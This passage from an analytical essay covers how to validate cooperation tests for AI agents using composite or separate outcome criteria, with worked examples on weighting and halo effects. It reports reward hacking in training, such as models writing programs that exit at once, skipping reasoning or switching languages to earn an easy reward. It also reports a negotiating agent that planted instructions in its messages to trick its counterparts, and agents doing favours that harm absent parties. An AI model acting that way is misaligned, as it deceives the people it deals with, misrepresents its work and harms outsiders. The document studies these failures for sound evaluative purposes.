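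If the cooperation score is the only predictor, a joint regression gives the same four slopes as four separate ones. It also estimates how the errors are related and provides a single overall check of whether the score is related to any of the outcomes. With 20 agents and four unrelated outcomes, the squares of the four coefficients must sum to about 0.45 to pass this check. The mixed test has a sum of 0.72, so it would pass easily, even though its correlation of 0.40 with the composite would not be significant. The broad test has a sum of only 0.16, so it would fail. The overall check doesn't show which outcome is responsible, so the tester still has to look at the separate coefficients.

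A joint model can also use each outcome to improve the estimates for the others, a method called *partial pooling*. The method estimates how much the coefficients differ beyond what noise would produce, then moves each one towards their average. Suppose a sample of 20 agents gives coefficients of 0.60, 0.30, 0.20 and −0.10 for four outcomes. On the z scale, their variance is 0.107, and noise would account for about 0.059 of that. A simple version of the method therefore keeps 45% of each coefficient's distance from the average. The 0.60 falls to 0.43, which is probably more realistic, and the −0.10 becomes +0.11.

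If that −0.10 was the coefficient for outsider welfare, pooling has turned a weak sign of harm to outsiders into mild reassurance. Pooling assumes that the four relationships are broadly alike, which people who want separate criteria doubt, and four coefficients are too few to show how alike they are. The tester can reasonably pool the rates of deadlock and broken agreements but should estimate outsider welfare separately, because a test can predict good results for the parties by favouring agents that shift burdens onto outsiders.

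## The case for doing both, according to purpose

A tester who records four outcomes separately can still add them up later, so testers may not have to choose between the two methods. Frank Schmidt and Leon Kaplan made this argument in a 1971 review of the debate. According to Dailey's summary, they found that the two camps had assumed different reasons for checking a test.

### Two reasons for checking a test

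Supporters of a composite assumed, usually without saying so, that an employer checks a test for practical and economic reasons. Schmidt and Kaplan noticed that none of these supporters mentioned the goal of better understanding how people do the job. Supporters of separate criteria thought this understanding was important, perhaps as important as the practical benefits.

The two goals require different measures. A composite measures economic value, such as how much each mechanic is worth to the bicycle shop per week. Finished repairs and ruined parts both affect the shop's earnings, so both belong in the total, whether or not they are correlated. A separate criterion measures behaviour and should reflect one kind of conduct.

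Schmidt and Kaplan therefore recommended doing both. The employer should weight the elements into a composite, "regardless of their intercorrelations", to make its decision, and the psychologist should analyse how the test relates to each element in order to understand the result. This is a good answer to Dunnette's objection to adding unrelated measures, because the employer's total isn't meant to describe what a worker is like.

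Dailey followed this advice with the bank tellers, checking a 30-question test of handling cash against four differently weighted composites and each of five measures. The results for the individual measures were essential to understanding how the test related to the composites.

Patricia Smith, another industrial psychologist, thought the purpose should decide which method to use. Guion reported in 1987 that she recommended "a rifle for small targets, a cannon for big ones", and a shotgun for people who can't aim very well. Dailey takes this to mean that an employer who wants a good all-round employee should use a composite, while one with very specific needs should keep the criteria separate. *Comparative Evaluation of Performance Using Multiple Criteria* (1963) had already listed the purpose of a measure first among three things to consider when devising a single score, ahead of the available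 information and the relationships between the criteria.

Once the data exist, calculating both the composite and the separate criteria takes almost no extra work, so Smith's rule has little advantage over Schmidt and Kaplan's. Smith's rule is more useful for planning a study, because recording outcomes costs money. A firm that worries only about broken contracts might reasonably decide not to measure the noise from its suppliers' factories. But if the firm later wants to use the study to choose an agent for general purchasing, it won't have the noise data it needs.

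Teaching material from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology lists four sources of bias in combining criteria: leaving out relevant elements, including irrelevant ones, using unequal units and weighting elements improperly. It says that several criteria are often best for judging a programme of organizational change because they give a fuller picture of its effects. This fits Schmidt and Kaplan's advice about understanding, but the material doesn't explain how to find the proper weights.

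### Choosing an agent and explaining what it does

An organization choosing an agent to deploy needs a composite, or some other rule for combining the outcomes. It should check the cooperation score against the result of that rule to find out whether the score will lead it to better choices.

The purpose also affects how accurate the records must be. Gottfredson points out that random error in a criterion does little harm when an employer uses it only to choose a test, provided the sample is large enough. Suppose two cooperation tests would correlate 0.60 and 0.40 with a perfect record of the outcomes. A noisy record might reduce these correlations to 0.42 and 0.28, but the first test would still have the higher correlation. The same noise matters much more if the organization skips the test and picks the agent with the best trial record, because that agent may just have been lucky. Gottfredson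 makes the equivalent point about promotions, where an employer using an unreliable measure rewards people for measurement errors.

Researchers who want to explain why agents cooperate need to see the outcomes separately. An agent that rarely gets into disputes may be good at predicting what the other side will accept, or it may accept whatever the other side offers. Both kinds of agent could produce the same dispute rate and joint surplus, but only the one that accepts any offer would consistently leave its owner with a poor share.

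If Kumar and colleagues had averaged their three grades, the slope for effort would have been about −0.039. That slope would be a fair summary for someone who valued the grades equally, but it would hide the gain in accuracy, which is probably the most interesting result for anyone studying the cause.

### Why a training target is different

A developer can also use the outcomes to train an agent. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries different actions, a program gives each result a score called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring actions more likely. A composite that ranks existing agents well can be a bad reward. Schmidt and Kaplan's advice was for employers choosing among people as they were, not for training them.

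Suppose the first hospital purchasing office writes down a formula that subtracts 1,000 from the joint surplus for each dispute. Agent P, with a surplus of 52,000 and ten disputes, scores 42,000. Agent Q, with 48,000 and four disputes, scores 44,000. The office sensibly picks Q.

A developer now trains a new agent on this formula. The agent could learn to accept any price a supplier asks, up to the full value of the goods to the hospitals. Joint surplus doesn't depend on the price, so accepting a high one doesn't lower the agent's score, and it avoids every dispute. If all the worthwhile purchases went through, the agent might score 55,000, far more than Q, while the suppliers kept nearly all of the gain. The formula worked for P and Q because neither behaved like this. Adding fairness to the formula would fix this problem, but the agent could then learn to make even splits at the expense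 of outsiders. A formula used for ranking only has to work for the agents on the list, but if it is also used as a training reward, it has to work for everything the agent might learn to do.

A defender of the composite can reply that training *should* raise whichever outcome is cheapest to raise. If avoiding a dispute is worth 1,000 and costs 200, the agent should avoid it. This is right if the formula includes everything that matters and the weights hold at every level, but people usually set weights with a limited range in mind. An office might pay 1,000 per dispute to go from ten disputes to four but much less to go from four to zero, since a buyer who never has a dispute may be overpaying.

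Employers have a milder version of the problem. Gottfredson warns that a measure which works well in research can deteriorate once pay or promotion depends on it, because workers and their supervisors game it. She cites a 1983 finding by Bartlett that scores on the same performance measure are sometimes uncorrelated when one set is collected for research and the other for appraisal. Training an AI agent on a measure is likely to make this worse, since training directly changes the agent to score higher.

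Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when developers combine a hard reward, such as for a correct answer, with an easy one, such as for a short answer. In their mathematical model, an AI can adopt an easy behaviour or a hard one. With probability η, it earns both rewards whichever it chooses. Otherwise, the easy behaviour always earns the easy reward, while the hard behaviour earns the hard reward with probability ρ and nothing the rest of the time. If each reward is worth 1 and the developer adds them, the easy behaviour's average advantage is:

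(1 − η)(1 − ρ)

This is positive unless η or ρ equals 1. Li and colleagues prove that, when it is positive, an idealized version of a popular training method always ends up at the easy behaviour, whatever the model did at first. In one calculation, the hard behaviour succeeded 90% of the time outside the shared cases and was initially nine times as common as the easy one. The easy behaviour still took over, although its average advantage was only 0.09. If correctness accounted for 90% of what the developer really wanted, the results would have improved at first and then got worse.

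Lowering the weight on the easy reward does not reliably stop a model from favouring the easy behaviour. If the easy reward counts for w and the hard reward for 1, the easy behaviour's advantage is (1 − η)(w − ρ), where ρ is the model's success rate on the hard task, so the easy behaviour wins whenever w is greater than ρ. A model that succeeds 30% of the time needs a weight below 0.3, and one that succeeds 5% of the time needs a weight below 0.05. The safe weight therefore depends on how good the model is at the hard task, which a committee deciding how much each outcome matters would have no reason to consider. Even if the easy behaviour is worth more at first, a model that switches to it may stop practising the hard one and never get better at it. In experiments by Li and colleagues, lowering the weight delayed the collapse without preventing it, and a weight that was safe for one size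 of model failed for another.

They trained models of 1.7 to 30 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. Some learned to write programs that exited immediately, which earned a reward for speed but solved nothing. One small model, asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, answered "1" instead of 4, without any working. *COPO* (2025) describes a similar problem with rewards for format and correctness, in which a model quickly learns to lay out its answers properly and neglects the reasoning.

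Simply adding rewards together can also distort training. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show in *MO-GRPO* that training then mostly follows whichever reward varies most. For two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, their formula gives correlations with the training signal of about 0.20 and 0.98. They trained a Llama model to translate English into Japanese that was both accurate and easy to read. Its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In an extreme case, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by replying in English, and scored 0.99 for readability.

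Ichihara and colleagues put the rewards on the same scale before adding them. The Llama model then scored 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy, and a separate AI judge chose its translations over the original model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% under the simple sum. However, rescaling doesn't make the hard reward easier to earn, and Li and colleagues found that this method could collapse in the same way as the others.

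They solve this by rewarding shortness only when the answer is correct. With this rule, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.581 on a measure of solving problems within four attempts, against 0.220 when they added the rewards together. Its answers were also 44% shorter than those of a model trained only for correctness. A developer could similarly give an agent credit for avoiding a dispute only if the dealing produced a surplus.

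This is indirect evidence about cooperation, because none of these rewards was a social outcome. But dispute avoidance looks like an easy reward, since an agent can often get it by giving in. Evenness can be easy too, as in Gallego's run where equality was perfect because no agent ate. Gallego's language model did better with the four social metrics, but it used them as feedback for rewriting its programs and didn't train on their sum. So developers may do better to keep outcomes separate in training too, at least where the model can use the details.

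The conditional reward also requires someone to decide which outcome comes first. Li and colleagues train a model briefly on each reward alone and give priority to the one that changes its behaviour least. This put correctness first in every setting they tried. But with four social outcomes, the outcome whose reward changes the model least might not matter most, and many people would object to choosing between fairness and the welfare of outsiders on that basis.

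Whatever the reward, the developer has to validate the cooperation test again on the trained agents. Training an agent to stop making threats may not improve how it treats outsiders, even if the untrained agents that rarely threatened anyone also treated outsiders well.

### When the two analyses disagree

Schmidt and Kaplan advise on when to combine outcomes, but they don't supply the weights. They also don't settle which agent to choose when one has the better composite score but a separate outcome makes a tester prefer the other. The two invented agents below have the same fairness and dispute rates.

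| Per 100 dealings | Agent M | Agent N |
|---|---|---|
| Joint surplus | 60,000 | 48,000 |
| Outsider welfare | −10,000 | 0 |
| **Composite, equal weights** | **50,000** | **48,000** |

If the organization chooses by the composite score, it should deploy M. The separate results show that outsiders lose 10,000, and a manager who finds this unacceptable could choose N by giving outsider welfare a weight above 1.2. But the composite no longer determines the choice if managers can change the weights whenever they dislike the winner. If they can never change the weights, the separate results can't affect the choice, even when they reveal an obvious mistake in the formula.

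A reasonable compromise is to allow changes only for reasons that would apply to any agent. The manager might learn, for example, that the losses fall on a few families who can't afford them, when the people who set the weights had assumed that thousands of customers would each lose a few pennies. That would justify a new rule, though disliking M's result would not. The organization should write the rule down and apply it to every candidate. Since the results for M and N prompted the change, the organization should ideally also test the rule on fresh dealings before relying on it.

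## Whether the four outcomes rise and fall together

Choosing between agents M and N was hard because the agent that produced more surplus also did more harm to outsiders. If agents that did well on one outcome usually did well on the others too, such conflicts would be rare, and a composite would lose little by adding the outcomes together. Ghiselli denied that job performance has a general factor of this kind. Researchers have since collected relevant data on both workers and AI agents.

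Researchers usually state the strength of a general factor as the share of the variation in the outcomes that it accounts for. If it accounts for the same share of every outcome, and nothing else links them, that share is also the correlation between any two. A factor that accounts for 60% of the variation therefore implies correlations of 0.6. Even with a correlation this high, if the results follow a normal distribution, about one in ten of the people in the top tenth on one outcome would be below average on another.

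### Airline clerks and ninety years of ratings

Inn and colleagues found that a single dimension accounted for 96.7% of the variation in their 11 measures of airline clerks' work, but they attributed this to their method rather than to a general factor. They adjusted the measures to have similar spreads but didn't subtract each measure's average. If almost every clerk enters bookings correctly and is rarely late, the averages alone reproduce most of the table of scores, whether or not the clerks who made the fewest errors were also the most punctual.

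They needed three dimensions to describe the measures adequately. They named the dimensions speed and accuracy, customer rapport, and sales ability. Customer rapport consisted mainly of finding sales leads and earning money from them. Sales ability oddly combined revenue and ticket sales with lateness and absence. The averages also influenced these groupings, so this combination doesn't show that good sellers were often late.

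Their description of individual clerks is better evidence that the dimensions were separate. They calculated how hypothetical clerks at opposite extremes of one pattern of performance would do in March. Between the two extremes, on comparable scales, sales ability rose from 1 to 69, while speed and accuracy fell slightly, from 234 to 226. High sales would have been a very poor guide to how accurately a clerk typed.

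Inn and colleagues still did not rule out a general factor above the three dimensions. They suggested that an airline could use this factor for every decision, or choose stewardesses for customer rapport and typists for speed and accuracy. They left later research to determine which approach led to better decisions.

In *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005) presented much more evidence for a general factor. They combined 90 years of studies that correlated supervisors' or colleagues' ratings of different aspects of workers' performance. After they corrected for four kinds of measurement error, a general factor accounted for 60% of the variation. If this is right, Ghiselli was wrong about many jobs, and an employer who adds up the ratings loses less than Ghiselli feared.

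But the 60% figure depends heavily on the corrections. *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, a paper in the debate about hiring tests, puts the general factor in the same analysis at 27.4% when it is calculated from uncorrected correlations between different raters. It also cites a finding from 2000 that only 21 to 25% of the variation in ratings comes from the worker being rated. The 60% estimates how unified performance would look with perfect measurement. It may be the right figure for deciding whether job performance is one thing, but an employer has to work with imperfect ratings.

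### How one rater can create a general factor

The most important of the four errors is *halo*, which occurs when a rater's overall impression of someone affects every rating. A manager who likes a bank teller may rate the teller as fast, accurate and polite without having noticed much about any of these qualities.

Suppose that speed and politeness are completely unrelated among a bank's tellers. The manager's rating of each quality is the teller's true level plus the manager's general impression, which has nothing to do with either quality. If T is the variance of the true levels and H is the variance of the impressions, the two ratings will correlate:

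r = H / (T + H)

If the manager's impressions vary as much as the tellers' true levels, the correlation is 0.5. Ratings of any number of other qualities made in this way would also correlate at 0.5, and an analyst would find a general factor accounting for half of the variation. The factor would exist in the data, but it would describe the manager's opinions rather than the tellers.

The analyst can check for a halo effect by having one manager rate speed and another rate politeness. The correlation drops to zero if the managers formed their impressions separately, but some of the halo will remain if they often discuss the staff with each other.

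Viswesvaran and colleagues estimated that halo inflated the correlations between different aspects of performance by 33% when one supervisor gave all the ratings, and by 63% when one colleague did. A true correlation of 0.45 would therefore look like 0.60 in a supervisor's ratings and 0.73 in a colleague's. This inflation is large, but too small to have created the whole general factor. Viswesvaran and Ones, in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, also conclude that halo alone doesn't explain why the ratings go together. They add that psychologists haven't agreed on what the general factor means or where it comes from. It is therefore risky to assume that AI agents have a similar one.

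The halo effect is less of a problem for outcomes that a tester can calculate from records, such as prices and broken agreements. But it could easily return if one language model reads each transcript and grades the agent for both fairness and its effect on outsiders. A polite agent might then get good marks for both. Using a different model for each grade would help, unless the same traits, such as politeness, inflated both models' grades.

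### Why splits are even at both ends

Among AI agents, joint surplus and fairness can be strongly related without being correlated. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had six language models play a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Each model played ten-round games against copies of itself, with instructions in five languages and payoffs on ten scales, for a total of 12,000 pairs of players.

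Han and colleagues plotted fairness against each pair's total payoff and found a V-shaped relationship. Pairs with low or high totals divided them evenly, while pairs in the middle divided them unevenly. The payoffs in *CoopEval*'s version of the game show why.

| One round | Payoffs | Total | Gap | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| One defects, one cooperates | 3 and 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
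| Both cooperate | 2 and 2 | 4 | 0 | 1.0 |

Two players who make the same choice always get the same payoff, so only a round in which one exploits the other can have unequal payoffs. Such a round also has the middle of the three totals. The total payoff therefore determines fairness exactly, but the correlation between total payoff and fairness over the three rows is 0.

The correlation also depends on which agents are tested. If they range from mutual defection to exploitation, as in the first two rows, surplus and fairness have a perfect negative correlation. If they range from exploitation to mutual cooperation, the correlation is perfectly positive. Two testers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a general factor from the same game without either making an arithmetic mistake. Plotting the outcomes before calculating any correlations would reveal the problem.

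A pair can leave the V by taking turns over several rounds. If each player exploits the other five times, both get 15 points. Their total of 30 is halfway between the 20 for constant defection and the 40 for constant cooperation, but it is split evenly. More generally, if one player exploits the other in a share a of the rounds and is exploited in a share b, the gap in their points per round is proportional to |a − b|.

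The models rarely achieved such a balance. The gap between the players correlated 0.90 with how often either exploited the other, although 32% of pairs finished with no gap. Han and colleagues conclude that inequality in this game is a sign that the players failed to coordinate, and shouldn't count as a separate aspect of their behaviour.

This is right for identical agents in a symmetrical game, but it doesn't apply to most bargaining. In the sale of the printing press, for example, the price changed the fairness of the deal but not the joint surplus, so a tester would have to measure fairness separately.

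The experiment also gives reason to doubt that the correlations are a fixed property of the agents. Multiplying all the payoffs by a constant shouldn't affect a player who cares only about payoffs, but it changed the models' behaviour considerably. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27% of its decisions on the smallest scale and 91% on one of the larger ones. Across all pairs, the gap between players showed no detectable trend with scale, perhaps partly because the models often moved in opposite directions and their changes cancelled out. A tester who used only one scale could easily find a different pattern of correlations.

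### Output, evenness and helpfulness in a team

The eight models in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* seem to fit a general factor better. Ten copies of each model worked on tasks that required information held by other copies. Agents lost nothing by sending information, and every agent was instructed to maximize the group's revenue. The experiment measured how many tasks the group completed, how evenly the agents shared them, and how often an agent answered a request truthfully. The last figure can exceed 100% because it includes unrequested help.

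| Model | Tasks completed | Evenness (1 − Gini) | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 0.965 | 108% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 0.922 | 88% |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 0.925 | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 0.890 | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 0.867 | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 0.783 | 66% |
| o3 | 34.4 | 0.794 | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 0.557 | 77% |

The models rank almost identically on output and evenness (rank correlation 0.95). The share of requests answered has a rank correlation of only 0.55 with each of these, and a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance with eight models. GPT-4.1-mini answered more requests than four of the other models but completed the fewest tasks. GPT-5-mini answered the fewest requests but came fifth in output.

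Part of the 0.95 follows mathematically from how many tasks each group completed. GPT-4.1-mini's ten copies completed about 12 tasks between them, so the tasks could not be split evenly. Handing out 12 tasks at random would produce a Gini coefficient of about 0.44 on average, and theirs was 0.443. This group may therefore look unfair only because it completed so few tasks. At the other extreme, perfect play gives every agent about 20 tasks, so a group that approaches the maximum has almost no room for inequality.

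Total output can also combine abilities that have little to do with each other. In one version of the experiment, software sent all the requests, which tested whether the agents would share. In another, software answered every request, which tested whether the agents could ask for the right information and finish their tasks. OpenAI's o3 achieved 15% of the best possible output in the first version and 95% in the second, while Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 86% and 26%. Across the eight models, the correlation between the two results was about −0.17. Eight models are too few to show that sharing and competence are unrelated, but the result gives no support for a general factor. We therefore can't safely infer which model will help its teammates from how much its team produces.

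### When reaching a deal drives everything

Negotiation provides better evidence, since the agents can reach many different deals and can also fail to reach any. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 278 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. In the final round, each agent negotiated with every other over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job contract. The chair negotiation was only about price, but the contracts covered several issues, and both sides could gain by giving way on the ones they cared about less. The competition included 180,098 negotiations.

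Another language model scored each agent's instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, such as friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, such as firmness in pressing its own interests. Vaccaro and colleagues then tested how the two scores related to value created (joint surplus), value claimed (the agent's own share) and the counterpart's satisfaction.

Warmer agents did better on all three, so a test of warmth would have predicted almost any composite of these outcomes. Much of this apparent general factor disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at negotiations that ended in a deal. Within that subset, warm agents in the contract negotiations earned *fewer* points for themselves, and warmth was no longer significantly related to value created. Dominant agents earned more when they reached a deal, but they reached one less often.

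Warm agents did better overall mainly because they avoided deadlock. Nobody gains anything when talks collapse, so an agent's results on every outcome depend on how often it reaches agreement. The effect is easy to reproduce with two invented agents that sell printing presses, where each press is worth a joint surplus of 40.

| | Warm agent | Hard agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own gain per deal | 18 | 22 |
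| Buyer's gain per deal | 22 | 18 |
| Deals per 100 negotiations | 90 | 60 |
| **Own total gain** | **1,620** | **1,320** |
| **Buyers' total gain** | **1,980** | **1,080** |
| **Joint surplus** | **3,600** | **2,400** |

The warm agent has the better total for itself, for the buyers and for both together, even though it settles for less in each deal. If the hard agent also closed 90 deals, it would earn 1,980 and leave the buyers with 1,620. The joint surplus would then be the same for both agents, so one side could gain only at the other's expense. The same agents can therefore appear to have a general factor when deals are hard to reach but not when almost every negotiation succeeds. A firm that buys standard parts from willing suppliers is closer to the second case.

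Some agents in the competition did well at nearly everything. In an early analysis, the agent with the best combined results, which prepared extensively before negotiating, reached agreement 81% of the time. It ranked in the 99th percentile for value created, the 93rd for value claimed and the 97th for counterpart satisfaction. Another agent claimed more value than any other by planting instructions in its messages that tricked counterparts into revealing what they would accept, but it ranked in the bottom 4% for counterpart satisfaction. Anyone designing a composite would have to decide how far the second agent's extra profit makes up for deceiving its counterparts.

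Being ruthless didn't reliably bring in more money either. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release about the competition, describes an agent told that only winning mattered. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible out of the deal. It claimed plenty of value and left its counterparts satisfied.

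These few striking cases from a large competition can't replace a correlation over all the agents. The analysis of warmth and dominance covers far more agents, and it suggests at least two dimensions. Warmth helps an agent reach agreement, while dominance helps it get a larger share. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant interaction between the two, so an agent's warmth didn't detectably change the effect of its dominance.

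Satisfaction is also an imperfect substitute for fairness. The counterparts were AI agents, and their ratings correlated 0.58 with ratings by humans, so the two shared about a third of their variance. A counterpart may also report satisfaction because an agent thanked it repeatedly, even if it got a poor deal. This would be another halo effect, making warm agents look fairer than they were.

Another bargaining experiment suggests that an agent can earn a high surplus even when other players often reject its offers. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several leading language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same trading games. The statistical agents extracted the highest surplus with aggressive offers that were frequently rejected. A rejected offer isn't necessarily a dispute, since the players may agree later.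 But a tester who treated rejections as a warning sign would have given lower marks to the agents with the highest surplus.

### When the gains come from outsiders

None of these experiments measured the effects on anyone outside the interaction. A general factor among the parties' outcomes is not evidence that outsiders benefit too, since in price collusion, for example, the parties gain because outsiders lose.

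Suppose two sellers' agents can each supply a product at a cost of 20 per unit, and customers buy 100 − p units in total at price p. If the sellers compete, they drive the price down to 20 and make no profit. If they agree on a higher price p and share the sales equally, their joint profit is (p − 20)(100 − p). The customers' gain, the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they do pay, is (100 − p)²/2.

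| Agreed price | Sellers' joint surplus | Change in customers' gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (competition) | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 1,200 | −1,400 |
| 60 | 1,600 | −2,400 |

Across these three prices, the correlation between joint surplus and outsider welfare is −0.98. The warmth that helps an agent reach agreement with a buyer may also help it reach an agreement with a competitor that benefits them both but harms outsiders.

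Not every deal has this conflict. Two firms that agree to share delivery vans might save money and also reduce traffic for everyone else, which would make the correlation positive. Whether it is positive or negative depends on where the gain comes from, and a tester can't learn that from the parties' own results.

The conflict can arise even when agents aren't pursuing a profit. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) found that, on tasks where harm to others was possible, 44% of the favours AI agents completed for one another harmed an absent party.

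## How far the choice of weights changes the verdict

If agents' favours to one another often harm people who aren't there, a cooperation test that predicts help may also predict harm. Whether the test appears to work then depends on how heavily the composite counts the harm. With all the outcomes in standard units, the formula for a composite's validity coefficient shows the effect of any set of weights:

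r = Σⱼ wⱼrⱼ / √(Σⱼ Σₖ wⱼwₖρⱼₖ)

The numerator is the sum of each outcome's validity rⱼ times its weight wⱼ. The denominator is the composite's standard deviation, and the sum inside it includes each outcome paired with itself, where the correlation ρ is 1. Doubling every weight doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so only the ratios between the weights matter.

### Four results for one test of bank tellers

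Dailey reports all the figures this formula requires. In the three months after the tellers took the cash-handling test, their banks recorded the dollar value of each teller's cash surpluses and shortages, the number of such errors, customers' complaints, and a supervisor's rating of how well the teller gave change. High numbers mean poor performance on four of these criteria, and Dailey reversed the ratings so that the same is true of them. If the test works, its validity coefficients should therefore be negative.

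| Criterion | Correlation with the test | Average correlation with the other criteria, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|
| Cash surpluses | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Cash shortages | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Number of errors | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Supervisor's rating (reversed) | −0.27 | 0.06 |
| Customer complaints | −0.11 | 0.03 |

With equal weights, the numerator of the formula is the sum of the five validities, −0.45. The denominator is the square root of the summed correlations among the criteria, √8.08, or 2.84. The composite's validity is therefore −0.45/2.84, or −0.16, which matches the figure Dailey reports.

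Dailey tried three other sets of weights. For the first, six experienced supervisors divided 100 points among the criteria according to how relevant each was to giving change. The second weighted each criterion by its average correlation with the others, to bring out any general factor. The third used 1 divided by that average, to favour criteria that had little in common with the rest.

The numbers in these formulas are *nominal weights*. An outcome's *effective weight* is the influence it really has on the composite, which also depends on its spread and its correlations with the other outcomes. One way to measure this is the share of the composite's variance that comes from the outcome. In standard units, this is:

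eⱼ = wⱼ Σₖ wₖρⱼₖ / Σᵢ Σₖ wᵢwₖρᵢₖ

Applying this to Dailey's figures shows why the four composites gave different results.

| Nominal weights | Effective weight of cash surpluses and shortages | Effective weight of ratings and complaints | Test's validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 86% | 1% | −0.03 |
| Supervisors' points | 51% | 11% | −0.13 |
| Equal | 53% | 26% | −0.16 |
| One divided by average correlation | 3% | 94% | −0.22 |

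Cash surpluses and shortages are so closely correlated that together they have a large influence on the composite even when every criterion gets the same nominal weight. Weighting by average correlation makes them most of the composite, and because the test predicts neither, its validity almost disappears. The inverse weights have the opposite effect, and complaints alone make up 74% of that composite.

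The best result came from emphasizing the two criteria that the supervisors considered least relevant. The ratings may not measure how well tellers give change. The test correlates 0.66 with a general mental ability test, and Dailey suspects that supervisors were rating intelligence instead.

A company selling the test would want to advertise the −0.22. Dailey recognizes this but sees nothing particularly deceptive in reporting the strongest relationship. That seems too lenient unless the company also says which other composites it tried.

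The choice between equal weights and the supervisors' weights makes little practical difference. The two composites share 94% of their variance, but the test's correlation is statistically significant only with the equal-weight composite. That correlation barely exceeds the significance threshold, which is about 0.157 for 157 tellers. Reporting only "valid" or "not valid" would therefore exaggerate the effect of the weights.

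A 1982 study of bank tellers suggests that weights usually matter little. Fralicx and Raju compared five ways of combining criteria for 117 tellers, and four gave almost identical results. The exception was *canonical weights*, which maximize the correlation between the combined criteria and the predictors.

In Dailey's results, the equal, supervisor and average-correlation composites correlate between 0.89 and 0.97 with one another, so they would rank the tellers in much the same order. Only the inverse weights give a very different ranking. Even so, the test's validity varies from −0.03 to −0.16 among the three similar composites. A test can therefore predict one composite noticeably better than another even when both rank workers similarly.

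### One game score and several weights on outsiders

The weights matter more when a test predicts one of the outcomes in the wrong direction. Suppose that an AI agent's score in a bargaining game has these correlations with its later results, and that the results have these correlations with each other:

| | Game score | Joint surplus | Fairness | Dispute avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint surplus | 0.40 | | | |
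| Fairness | 0.10 | 0.2 | | |
| Dispute avoidance | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |
| Outsider welfare | −0.20 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

With a weight of 1 on everything, the top line of the formula is 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.60. The bottom line is √5.4, or 2.32, so the composite's validity is 0.26. Changing only the weight on outsider welfare gives:

| Weight on outsider welfare | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
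| Validity of the game score | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0 | −0.04 |

The score is moderately useful to someone who ignores outsiders and useless to someone who gives them a weight of 4. That is the break-even point because the other three validities add up to 0.80 and each unit of weight on outsiders subtracts 0.20. The correlations among the outcomes don't affect the break-even point. They change only the denominator, which is always positive, so they can change the size of a validity coefficient but not its sign.

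A weight of 4 is extreme because outsider welfare then accounts for 79% of the composite's variance. Most people would probably choose a lower weight and get a composite with some positive validity. But at a weight of 2, outsider welfare accounts for 45% of the variance, and the composite's validity is less than half of what it is when outsider welfare is left out.

These weights are in standard units, which can be misleading. Suppose that joint surplus has a standard deviation of 6,000 across the agents and outsider welfare has a standard deviation of 2,000. Giving both a weight of 1 then treats each unit of money lost by outsiders as equal to three units gained by the parties. Counting everyone's money equally would require an outsider weight of one third, which would give a validity of 0.34.

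The tester therefore still has to decide how much each outcome is worth after putting them in standard units. Standardizing also makes the exchange rate between outcomes depend on which agents the tester included. If outsiders' money varied twice as much across the next group of agents, each unit of it would count half as much under the same weight of 1.

### Where the weights come from

In the 1930s, the psychologists Edgerton and Kolbe listed six ways of choosing weights. In Dailey's summary, Nagle grouped them by whether they emphasized relevance, reliability or a general factor. Nagle objected mainly that the statistical methods don't account for how relevant each criterion is to success.

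Nagle thought that psychologists came to weight criteria by reliability because they valued consistent measurement too highly. For AI agents, this method would give more weight to joint surplus, which a tester can often calculate from transaction records, than to outsider welfare, which somebody has to estimate.

Other methods try to find what the criteria have in common. According to Nagle, weighting by average correlation exaggerates any general factor. *Factor analysis*, which looks for a small number of patterns behind many measures, can help an analyst avoid counting the same thing twice, but the analyst still has to decide how to weight the factors. Edgerton and Kolbe preferred weights that separated every pair of people as clearly as possible, which Nagle considered useful only if success consists of one factor.

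The tester can also choose the weights that maximize the test's validity. Nagle objected that fitting the definition of success to the test reverses the purpose of validation, which is to help an employer find a test that predicts success.

The invented game score shows how serious this objection is. For the reliability method, the assumed reliabilities are 0.9 for joint surplus, 0.8 for fairness, 0.7 for dispute avoidance and 0.2 for outsider welfare. The table rescales each set of weights so that joint surplus has a weight of 1.

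| Method | Fairness | Dispute avoidance | Outsider welfare | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Reliability | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Average correlation | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Best prediction | −0.01 | 0.62 | −0.38 | 0.44 |

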